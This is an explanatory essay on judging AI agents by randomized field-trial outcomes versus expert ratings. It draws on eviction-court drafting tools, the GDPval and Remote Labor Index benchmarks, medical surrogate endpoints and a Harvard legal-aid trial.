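# Judging deployed AI agents by field-trial outcomes or by expert ratings

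## What an expert rating measures and what a field trial measures

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task of several steps, such as researching a legal question and drafting a court paper, with little supervision. Researchers can judge its work in two main ways. They can ask people who do that job for a living whether the agent's work is good, or they can offer the agent to a randomly chosen group and later compare how that group fared with a group that wasn't offered it. Medicine adopted random assignment in the mid-twentieth century and now expects it for new drugs, but law has hardly used it. The Practice's *The Access to Justice Lab* (2017) counted six published randomized trials of American legal services in the 140 years since the first legal aid organization opened.

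Eviction court shows how the two methods differ. A California landlord who wants to evict a tenant files a lawsuit, and the tenant must file a form called an answer within ten days, according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Notice of Unlawful Detainer (Eviction) Lawsuit*. A tenant who misses the deadline risks a default judgment, which a court enters against someone who did not respond or appear. Stanford's Rhode Center counted about 47,000 eviction cases filed in Los Angeles County in 2023. More than half of the tenants filed no answer, and about a third of the cases ended in default, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). Nearly 92% of the landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of the tenants.

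Students at Stanford have built a prototype of an AI tool that drafts a tenant's answer in an eviction case. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes how it is meant to work. A volunteer at an eviction clinic uploads the landlord's warning notice, and the software flags legal defects in it. The volunteer then asks the tenant about other defenses, and the software fills in the form. None of the course's prototypes, including this one, was ready for wide release in the summer of 2026.

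Suppose a legal aid group finishes such a tool and offers it to tenants. A panel of lawyers can determine in an afternoon whether a housing lawyer would accept the tool's draft. Finding out whether fewer tenants lose their homes when they are offered the tool takes several months of court cases and a comparison group of tenants who did not get the offer.

### The terms

A *work product* is what an agent or a professional hands over, in this case the completed answer. An *expert rating* is a practitioner's judgment of a work product, either against a standard ("acceptable") or against another work product ("better"). It is a *blind rating* if the practitioner does not know whether a person or an AI produced the work. Without blinding, a lawyer who distrusts chatbots may rate an answer lower because an AI wrote it. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark collects blind ratings across many occupations.

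A rating depends on who gives it and on what that person can see. The Stanford eviction team had two experienced reviewers label the same set of made-up notices. Hagan and Al Haider report that the reviewers' labels differed from each other roughly as often as each reviewer's differed from the model's, so neither set could serve as the answer key. Some of the model's apparent errors were disagreements among experts. Another team in the course built a chatbot that interviews disabled tenants and drafts a letter asking the landlord for an accommodation. In a long conversation, the model could lose an early request and produce a fluent, professional letter that left out the support animal the tenant had called about. A lawyer who rates that letter without seeing the conversation can't tell that the request is missing.

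The *outcome* is what happens to the person the work is meant to help, such as an eviction judgment, a dismissal or a move. A *field trial* is a randomized trial in the real setting, with real users and consequences. Randomization means that something unrelated to the person's case decides who is offered the help being tested. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026), a registered trial of redesigned court notices in Los Angeles, sorts tenants by the last digit of the case number, which the clerk assigns in order of filing. The *control group* is the people who do not get the offer or who get the usual service. Because only the digit determines who is in which group, the groups should start out alike in rent owed, command of English and willingness to fight the case. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance can explain, the offer caused the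 difference.

Practitioners cannot learn from experience how their clients would have fared without them. A housing lawyer sees only the clients she took on, and some who kept their homes would have kept them without her. The Practice presents this to lawyers as the question of whether they did the client any good, as distinct from whether something good happened to the client.

A trial of this kind directly measures the *effect of the offer*, which is the difference in outcomes between everyone offered the service and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. The *effect of use* is the difference that actually using the service makes. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, report that a great many readers of their drafts objected "with startling force" that only actual representation mattered. They reply that an offer is all that a legal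 aid office controls, and that its effect reflects facts that a study of users alone would miss. If only 3% of the people offered a lawyer ended up with one, the office would be wasting its effort however well those few did. If 98% of the people it turned away found help elsewhere, the office might not be needed. They also give an ethical reason, which is that researchers can randomize an offer but may not force a client to accept a lawyer or stop a client who was turned away from finding another.

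People choose whether to use a tool, and those who use it differ from those who don't. Invented numbers show how much this can matter. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 tenants are offered the drafting tool, 1,000 are not, and 500 of those offered use it. The users are the better-organized half. Without the tool, 40% of them would have lost their homes, compared with 60% of the non-users. The tool lowers the users' figure to 36%. In the offered group, 180 users and 300 non-users lose their homes, or 48% of the group, compared with 50% of the control group. Offering the tool therefore lowers the rate by 2 percentage points, while using it lowers the users' rate by 4 points. An analyst can recover the effect of use by dividing 2 points by 0.5, the share of the offered group who used the tool, if the offer helps only through use and nobody in the control group gets the tool.

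An analyst with no control group would compare users with non-users, find 36% against 60%, and attribute the 24-point difference to the tool. Twenty of those points are a *selection effect*, a difference that exists because users and non-users were already different kinds of people or had different cases. Greiner and Pattanayak thought this comparison was so clearly invalid that they never ran it on their own data.

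A simple before-and-after comparison of an existing tool would have the same problem. The Tenant Power Toolkit is an online questionnaire, programmed by hand with housing lawyers, that writes legal answers for California tenants facing eviction. Ferrer and Appel (2024) estimate in *The Tenant Power Toolkit in 2023* that 7% to 11% of such tenants in Los Angeles County used it, depending on the month. About a third of its users were referred by Stay Housed LA, a public eviction defense program. These users had already looked for help within days of receiving court papers, so they might have done better than their neighbors even without the toolkit.

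### From a good draft to a changed decision

A better draft can help a tenant only if she uses the tool and files the answer it produces, someone at the court reads that answer, and it changes a decision that would otherwise have gone against her.

Many tenants drop out early. The toolkit's 7% to 11% share came after more than a year of workshops, referrals and a telephone line. A tenant who finishes a draft still has to get it to the court in time. Hagan and Al Haider report that a speaker warned the students about tools that do one task for the user and then leave her to manage the next one alone.

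Courts also sometimes miss what is in the papers before them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 California debt collection cases that had ended in default judgments. The researchers found defects that required amendment in 32% of the cases, and defects serious enough that there should have been no judgment in 4%. Nobody had answered these cases, so other kinds of cases may differ, but the results make it hard to assume that a court will act on a sound legal point just because it is in the file.

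Good legal work may do little to change a tribunal's decision. Greiner and Pattanayak found no detectable gain in wins from a well-regarded Harvard clinic's offers of representation, and they list several possible reasons. The people who seek help may be unusually competent and motivated, the tribunal may be easy to use without a lawyer, or the issues may be simple. In any of these situations, an expert could correctly rate the lawyering highly even if outcomes didn't change. Greiner and Pattanayak therefore warn against treating the effect on outcomes as a grade for the lawyer.

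Because only some cases get through each step, a large gain in quality can produce only a small gain in outcomes. The table shows this for three versions of the drafting tool, each offered to 1,000 tenants. All the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that an unacceptable draft has no effect on the outcome.

| | Old version | Better drafts | Old drafts, easier filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants offered the tool | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
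| Tenants who use it | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Users who file the draft | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |
| Acceptable drafts among those filed | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) | 180 (60%) |
| Cases that an acceptable draft changes (1 in 10) | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Between the old version and the one with better drafts, the share of acceptable work rises from 60% to 90%. Any panel of lawyers would notice that, and a developer would announce it. It puts 60 more good drafts before the court and changes 6 more outcomes, a gain of 0.6 percentage points among the tenants offered the tool:

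0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006

The factors are the share of people who use the tool, the share of users who file, the rise in the share of acceptable drafts, and the share of good drafts that change a case. If any one of them is close to zero, the others hardly matter. In the last column, the developers spent their effort on filing and got the same 6 extra outcomes, but the drafts are no better than before, so expert raters would see no improvement.

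A gain of 0.6 points is also very hard to detect. Bernal and Caspi plan to enroll 20,000 cases and measure the share of tenants who file an answer, which is about 40% under the current notice. They calculate an 80% chance of detecting a 1.9-point difference from text-message reminders, the component with the most cases. For the same chance of detecting a difference between any single combination of components and the current notice, the difference would have to be 4.3 points. On a yes-or-no outcome with a similar starting rate, a trial with 20,000 cases would usually miss the effect in the table. If it found no difference, the better drafts could have had either no effect or a small one.

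Besides defaults, dismissals and eviction orders, the researchers will record whether the tenant used an online answer tool, whether anyone filed an answer and whether anyone came to a hearing. If outcomes do not change, those records should help identify the step at which the help stopped having an effect.

### When a rating can stand in for the outcome

Field trials are slow, and nobody will run one for each new version of a model. The usual substitute is a *surrogate measure*, something quick to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. For example, the share of drafts that lawyers accept is a surrogate for the share of tenants who keep their homes. The study of default judgments also uses surrogates. Its researchers built an AI assistant for court staff who check these cases, and in a simulated court it raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by over 25%. The outcome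 of interest is whether a real court then enters fewer wrong judgments, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over. The Stanford group now plans to test the assistant in the Los Angeles court.

Medicine has the longest experience with surrogates, because a blood test or a heart tracing comes back years before the deaths it may predict. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition. A measure is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, sets out how he turned this into conditions that one can check. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and a treatment that moves the surrogate must move the average risk of the outcome. The demanding condition is that the surrogate capture everything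 the treatment does to the outcome. Write *T* for the outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the group, treated or control. Prentice stated the condition for the rate at which patients reach an event over time; for a yes-or-no outcome it becomes

*P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*)

Once we know the surrogate's value, knowing whether a person received the treatment doesn't help us predict her outcome any better. If the rating is a perfect surrogate, two tenants whose answers get the same rating are equally likely to lose their homes, even if only one of them had the AI tool.

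A tool that helps tenants draft their answers can also affect the outcome of a case in ways that don't depend on the quality of the draft, and even a careful rating of the draft won't reveal them. A tenant who wrote her own answer may understand it better when the judge asks about it. A tenant who used the tool may have learned from its questions that a broken heater is a defense, and so brought photographs. If the tool also sends a reminder of the hearing date, it may get people to court who would have stayed at home.

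Researchers usually test the condition by checking that the treatment improves the outcome, that it improves the surrogate, that the surrogate and the outcome are associated, and that the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists these four criteria in a study of multiple sclerosis. Checking them requires a trial that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome, so someone has to run the slow study before anyone can rely on the quick one. The last criterion is also too easy to meet in a small trial, because a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance.

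*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and the 2024 guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as important in concept but of limited use in practice. One later approach in the guideline requires, among other things, that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it has affected the surrogate. Expert ratings of drafts would also fail this requirement if the reminders do any good. Few surrogates are perfect, and an imperfect one can still be useful for ruling out hopeless versions of a tool, but it is dangerous to treat it as the result.

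The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known case in which doctors did so. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation and death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the reasoning that a drug that suppresses the extra beats should therefore prevent deaths. American regulators had approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a different and more sustained rhythm disorder. The trial began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

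*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a trial of 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers assigned 755 to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to placebo. They stopped after ten months on average because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to treat, occurred at 3.6 times the placebo rate.

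The drugs improved the surrogate by suppressing the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, but they also provoked lethal rhythms. A patient on flecainide was in more danger than a patient on placebo with an equally quiet heart tracing, so in Prentice's terms the tracing did not capture the drug's effect. Detecting this required a control group and a count of deaths, because reading the tracings more carefully would not have revealed it.

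A less clear-cut legal example comes from an Arizona housing court. In *Eviction by Design*, Bernal (2019) describes a trial in which he and Andy Yuan randomly assigned tenants to receive self-help materials, which Bernal had developed with input from both experts and users. The materials linked to a website that used no AI, where tenants could look into their defenses and have the software fill in answers and counterclaims. Bernal and Yuan found no evidence that the materials improved attendance or case outcomes, and tenants who received them were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money.

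Their later article also reports worse results for some groups, summarized in the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). Hispanic tenants who got the materials were more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that removes a tenant from the home. Bernal and Yuan suspect that some tenants who would have paid or settled instead contested the case, but not well enough to win, and that some landlords retaliated. This is conjecture, and subgroup results are less reliable than results for a whole trial. But if it is right, the materials affected outcomes partly through landlords' reactions, which a panel of lawyers could not see by reading the materials.

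### Weak drafts that help

A rating can also understate a draft's value. The table above counted an unacceptable draft as worth nothing, which is often wrong in eviction court. Gary Blasi, a law professor and one of the lawyers behind the toolkit, told CalMatters (2022) that it "really pained" him "to see tenants lose cases" because they hadn't filed a piece of paper. An answer that a housing lawyer would mark down for thin facts or a missed defense can still prevent a default. It also gives the tenant at least ten days, according to CalMatters, to find a lawyer and file an amended version.

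Legal aid groups in Los Angeles came to rely on this. Ferrer and Appel explain that assigning a tenant to a lawyer often took longer than the five days tenants then had to file an answer, so Stay Housed LA sent everyone who asked for legal help to the toolkit first. Attorneys could fix the answer later. In the invented example, 80 of the 200 drafts filed under the old version were unacceptable. If each of those still prevented a default, most of the tool's value comes from getting any answer filed at all, and the rise from 60% to 90% acceptable is a smaller improvement.

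What a field trial shows depends on which outcome it counts. Ferrer and Appel complain of businesses that charge Spanish-speaking tenants hundreds of dollars for shoddy paperwork, which gains the tenants time but does not let them fight the case and stay in their homes. A trial that counted default judgments would record that paperwork as a success. One that counted evictions might find that it had no effect, and one that counted weeks of housing would find a result somewhere in between. Bernal and Caspi hope to look beyond court records and, if they can link the data, use credit files and mobile phone locations to learn how tenants' finances held up, when they moved, and how long they took to settle somewhere stable.

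## Blind expert ratings of AI work

GDPval is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that OpenAI released in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do paid office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose to measure the work itself because statistics on adoption and economic growth, though informative, arrive late. A new technology can take decades to spread, but experts can rate a model's work before anyone has adopted it.

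### How GDPval produces a score

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, for a total of 44. They recruited people with at least four years of experience in those occupations, and an average of 14. Recruits also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

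These experts based the 1,320 tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request and the work product that the expert made in response. About two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one file, such as a spreadsheet, a photograph or an engineering drawing, and some come with dozens. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, with revisions between reviews. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

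A model receives the request and the files and must return a finished work product without asking questions. A grader from the same occupation then sees the request and the files, ranks two or more unlabeled work products, and must explain the ranking in writing. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

For the published scores, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Each model tried each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison with the human expert's work is a win, a tie or a loss for the model. The usual headline score is

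(wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

If a model wins three of the nine comparisons on a task, ties one and loses five, it scores 44% if ties count as wins and 33% if only wins count. The public leaderboard gives both kinds of figure, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Readers need to know which one they are looking at, because a model that tied with the human every time would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

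The best model at GDPval's launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6% wins or ties. Scores rose quickly after that. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch page for the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists many benchmark results but no GDPval score.

The testing company Artificial Analysis separately ranks models on GDPval tasks using an Elo scale, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the top models are almost level. The ranking can't be converted into a percentage of wins or ties against a human expert.

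### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who had already done the work for someone else. Each project includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Many are in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and product design, where the work product is not a document.

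Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides the verdict. The AI's work fails if "a reasonable client" would not accept it. It passes if such a client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a third verdict covers work that is better than the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that get either of the two passing verdicts.

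The evaluators know which work is the professional's, so these ratings, unlike GDPval's, are not blind. The researchers had tried giving evaluators a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Many of the failures were easy to spot. Across the agents tested, 17.6% of the work products had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including a video that ran 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes.

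The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models account for only part of the rise. The newer agents could work on a project for up to 24 hours and use more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5, which costs more to run, also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50.

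### Acceptable work and better work

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on one benchmark and produced acceptable work on 6.3% of projects in the other. This may partly be because a client's acceptance is harder to win than a grader's preference, but the tasks also differ. An AI that writes an excellent memo may be unable to operate the software needed to make a 3D model of a bathroom, and would then fail that task under either standard. Measuring the effect of the standard requires both kinds of judgment on the same work.

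For GDPval, OpenAI took a sample of the tasks that GPT-5, an older model, had lost to the human expert and asked other experts how bad its work was. They rated nearly half of it acceptable but weaker than the human's. In another 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and thought the model's work was better. They rated the remaining 29% or so unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis.

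GPT-5's win rate in the same paper was 39%. If the sample was typical, and if the winning work was all usable, the share of its work that a professional could have used was about

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.82

By this rough estimate, a model that lost most of its comparisons still produced usable work about four times out of five. Acceptability was the easier standard because the human's work was usually good, so the model's work could be worse and still be usable.

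The Remote Labor Index shows the opposite pattern. At launch, Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro had pass-or-fail automation rates of 2.5% and 0.8%, a difference of four projects. Evaluators also compared the agents' work in pairs, and Manus came out 98 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. In most of those pairs, no client would have accepted either piece of work, but the comparisons showed that Manus was regularly closer to succeeding.

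Expert preferences between two drafts are more sensitive than acceptability ratings, which helps a developer choose between two versions of a model. Acceptability ratings are usually more relevant to a legal aid group deciding whether to offer a tool at all, because the draft experts prefer may still be too poor for a tenant to use.

Both benchmarks also compare the AI with a paid professional, which is often the wrong comparison. Few tenants in eviction court have a lawyer. A draft that experts rate below an experienced lawyer's could still be much better than what the tenant would have filed alone. A field trial compares tenants who use the AI with tenants who file alone.

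### How often graders agree

GDPval's human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. That is a lot of disagreement when judging a single work product, but much of it should cancel out over 1,980 comparisons. A preference that the graders share won't cancel out. If most of them are swayed by an attractive layout, more grading will only measure that preference more precisely.

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable, and 56.9% of the time on which of two AI work products was better, where chance would give 33%. The first figure is weak evidence that acceptability is easier to judge, because almost all the work failed at the time, which makes agreement nearly automatic. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement on borderline work is a harder test, and there will be more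 of that work as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

Because expert graders are slow and expensive, both groups have tried to automate the grading. OpenAI trained a model to compare GDPval work products, and its judgments matched those of human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

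The Center for AI Safety's experience suggests this caution is justified. Its researchers built an AI judge that opens both work products in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. They adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
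|---|---|---|
| Older models used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. Center for AI Safety researchers think this happened because judging the work takes the same computer skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, and it made the picture with an image generator instead of using the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to catch this.

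An automated grader is a proxy for an expert rating, which is itself a proxy for the outcome. It can help rank successive versions of a tool, but its estimate of how many drafts are good enough may be badly wrong, and the error may grow with each new model.

### Rating legal answers

GDPval's experts include people who have worked at large law firms such as Kirkland & Ellis and White & Case. Legal work at such firms usually goes to a colleague or client who can question it, but a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice often can't tell a correct answer from a confidently stated wrong one.

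In *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help* (2023), Margaret Hagan, who directs the Stanford Legal Design Lab, proposed 22 criteria for judging an AI system's answer to a person with a civil legal problem, such as one about housing. She asked legal aid lawyers, staff of court self-help centers and managers of legal help websites to review them. The criteria cover more than legal accuracy, since an accurate answer is of little use to someone who can't understand it or act on it.

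One overall grade would be too coarse for a California tenant's question about court papers. Suppose an answer explains eviction law well but says she has thirty days to respond, when she has ten. A grader impressed by the explanation might prefer it to a curt answer with the right deadline, even though the wrong deadline could lead to a default judgment. With separate criteria, graders can count that error as a failure whatever else the answer gets right. The answer should also tell her which form to file and where to find free help nearby, and a lawyer from another state might not notice if those details were wrong or missing.

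Experts can still disagree when they rate each criterion separately. The two experienced reviewers in Stanford's eviction project disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the model, even though they were only labeling defects in notices. The Remote Labor Index team had trouble with checklists, which could also fail here because an answer could meet every criterion and still leave a frightened tenant unsure what to do first.

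Blinding matters at least as much in law as elsewhere. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Niko Grupen, head of applied research at the legal software company Harvey, praises the model for working like a "discerning lawyer" and pointing out unsupported assumptions. His opinion is informed, but he knew whose model he was judging, and the page does not include how often a lawyer would have found the model's work acceptable.

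### The case for ratings

Experts can rate AI work quickly enough to assess a new model before its developer replaces it. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index needs about 11 minutes to decide whether a project is acceptable. GDPval comparisons take an hour or more each, but even at that pace a small panel can assess a model in days or weeks.

Expert ratings can also cover far more kinds of work than anyone could test in field trials. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations. With that many tasks, they could test whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few tasks or steadily across most of them, and they found mainly steady, broad improvement.

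The strongest argument for ratings may be that they can catch rare, serious errors before anyone gets hurt. About 3% of GPT-5's losing work products on GDPval were catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all its work if the sample was typical. At that 1.8% rate, experts who read 200 work products would have a 97% chance of encountering at least one catastrophic error, although they would still have to recognize it. If an eviction tool made errors at the same rate and each error made a tenant lose her case, the share of tenants who lose would rise by 1.8 percentage points. That is slightly less than the smallest effect that Bernal and Caspi expect to detect reliably in their trial of 20,000 cases. A trial like theirs could miss the harm, or detect it only after hundreds of tenants had lost their cases because of it.

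For the same reason, experts often rate AI output even when researchers also follow the people it was meant to help. In a study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, physicians rated the AI's output and researchers also followed the patients.

Developers can also learn what to fix from graders' written reasons. GPT-5 lost on GDPval mainly because of formatting. More than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. OpenAI's researchers wrote a longer prompt that told the model to turn its pages into images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A trial that found no effect on sales or court judgments would not have revealed the black squares.

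### What graders don't see

The improvement in formatting also shows how much appearance can affect the ratings. The new prompt told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, but most of its instructions were about fonts, layouts and file types. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 overall and was especially strong on aesthetics, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy. Paying clients care about appearance too, so the graders weren't necessarily wrong to reward it. But a tenant's answer in an eviction case goes on a standard court form, so its design matters little, and a wrong date can lose the case.

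Style can also reveal which model produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the content, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognized some of the models. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

Length may also bias ratings. A longer answer has more chances to include what a grader is looking for, but it may leave a person in trouble worse off if the step she has to take today is on the third page. OpenAI reports "length-adjusted" scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to health questions, though the grader there is an AI model.

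The tasks are more clearly defined and self-contained than most work. GDPval describes its tasks as precisely specified, with no back-and-forth, whereas in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is. GDPval tested how much this matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on conversations between people, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with a client or a team.

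Tenants rarely give all the relevant details at the start, and a grader who sees only the draft can't tell what is missing, as with the letter that didn't mention the support animal.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they say the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do a whole job.

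The Remote Labor Index excludes work that "requires waiting to evaluate". Mazeika and colleagues give the example of search engine optimization, which means changing a website so that it ranks higher in search results. A client can't judge that work by looking at it and has to wait to see whether more visitors come. The results of much legal help, medicine and teaching also take time to appear. Excluding such projects made sense because the benchmark relies on evaluators' verdicts, but its automation rate therefore doesn't show how well AI agents do work that has to be judged by its outcomes, as in a field trial.

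Even for ordinary office work, the value of a good draft depends on what the recipient has to do with it. Patwardhan and colleagues worked this out for a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time she spends checking, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time she would need to do the task alone. For GPT-5 these were about 4.5 minutes, 109 minutes, 39% and 404 minutes, which adds up to about 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but the two together were only 1.12 times as fast. With the same checking time, even a model that always won would make her no more than 3.6 times as fast. The calculation assumes that she catches all the bad work, and the authors note that it leaves out the cost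 of catastrophic mistakes. A tenant without a lawyer can't do the checking at all.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) later compared GDPval scores with business customers' use of its most capable models. Departments whose kind of work saw larger GDPval gains with GPT-5.6 tended to increase their use of these models faster. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). OpenAI's researchers conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but don't account for everything that influences it. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because with only 19 departments, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about 15% of the time if there were no relationship. Usage is also only an early step toward an outcome, since an office can send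 a model three times as many requests without its clients being any better off.

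## The Harvard trial of legal help in unemployment appeals

The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau is a law office that Harvard Law School students run under the supervision of faculty and staff lawyers. It was well regarded for representing people in unemployment benefit appeals. Greiner and Pattanayak tested whether its offers of free representation helped people win their appeals. Between 2008 and 2010, they randomly assigned 207 people who had called the bureau either to get an offer or to be turned away with a list of other places to try. The offers made no detectable difference to who won, and they delayed decisions by about two weeks.

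### The clinic and the hearing

A Massachusetts worker who loses her job through no fault of her own can collect unemployment benefits. A claims adjuster at the state unemployment agency contacts her and her former employer, gathers the documents and makes a first decision. Employers have a reason to object, because their unemployment taxes rise when former employees collect. Whoever loses can appeal to an administrative judge, who hears the case afresh. These judges decided 21,682 appeals in 2009. Workers won about 47% of the appeals they brought and about 75% of those brought by employers.

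Greiner and Pattanayak sat in on three hearings. The judge explained the procedure, put the adjuster's documents into the record and questioned each witness before either side did. The rules against hearsay did not apply, and two of the hearings took less than an hour. Lawyers could submit a brief, but they had to write it before hearing the testimony, so some judges did not read it until they had drafted their decisions. An expert might rate such a brief highly even though it had no influence on the case.

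About four students applied for each place at the clinic. A student who took an unemployment case copied the agency's file, interviewed the client, researched the law, looked for witnesses and prepared the client for questions from both sides. At the hearing, the student asked any questions the judge had left out, objected to weak evidence and made a closing statement. One of the judges told the researchers that "the Harvard kids know their cases," which is an expert rating, though neither blind nor systematic.

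### How the trial assigned offers

The clinic had long received more callers than it could represent. During the trial, a student interviewed each caller by telephone, read out a description of the study and asked for consent. Only two or three eligible callers refused. Appeals move quickly, so the researchers had to tell the clinic within 24 hours whether to offer representation.

The clinic wanted most of its cases in September and October, when new students were eager for their first hearings. The researchers therefore randomized each case separately and changed the odds of an offer about every eight weeks. A caller early in the semester usually had a 50% or 75% chance, while a later caller might have 25%. In total, 78 callers got an offer and 129 did not.

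Because callers in September might differ from callers in December, Greiner and Pattanayak weighted each case by the inverse of its chance of being assigned to its group. Someone who got an offer when the chance was 25% counts as four people, and someone who got one when the chance was 50% counts as two. This removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise. They would have preferred to randomize all the cases at once into two equal groups.

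The two groups were similar in education, race, type of case and most other respects, but 60% of those offered help were men, compared with 46% of the rest. An imbalance or two is normal when researchers compare this many characteristics, and adjusting for this one in several ways did not change the conclusions. The state agency supplied the appeal results, so the trial did not depend on claimants answering a survey.

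### What happened to the claimants

| | Offered help | Not offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 78 | 129 |
| Had a representative from any source | over 90% | about 39% |
| Won the appeal | 76% | 72% |
| Average days from interview to decision | 53 | 37 |
| Won, among those first denied benefits | 70% | 65% |

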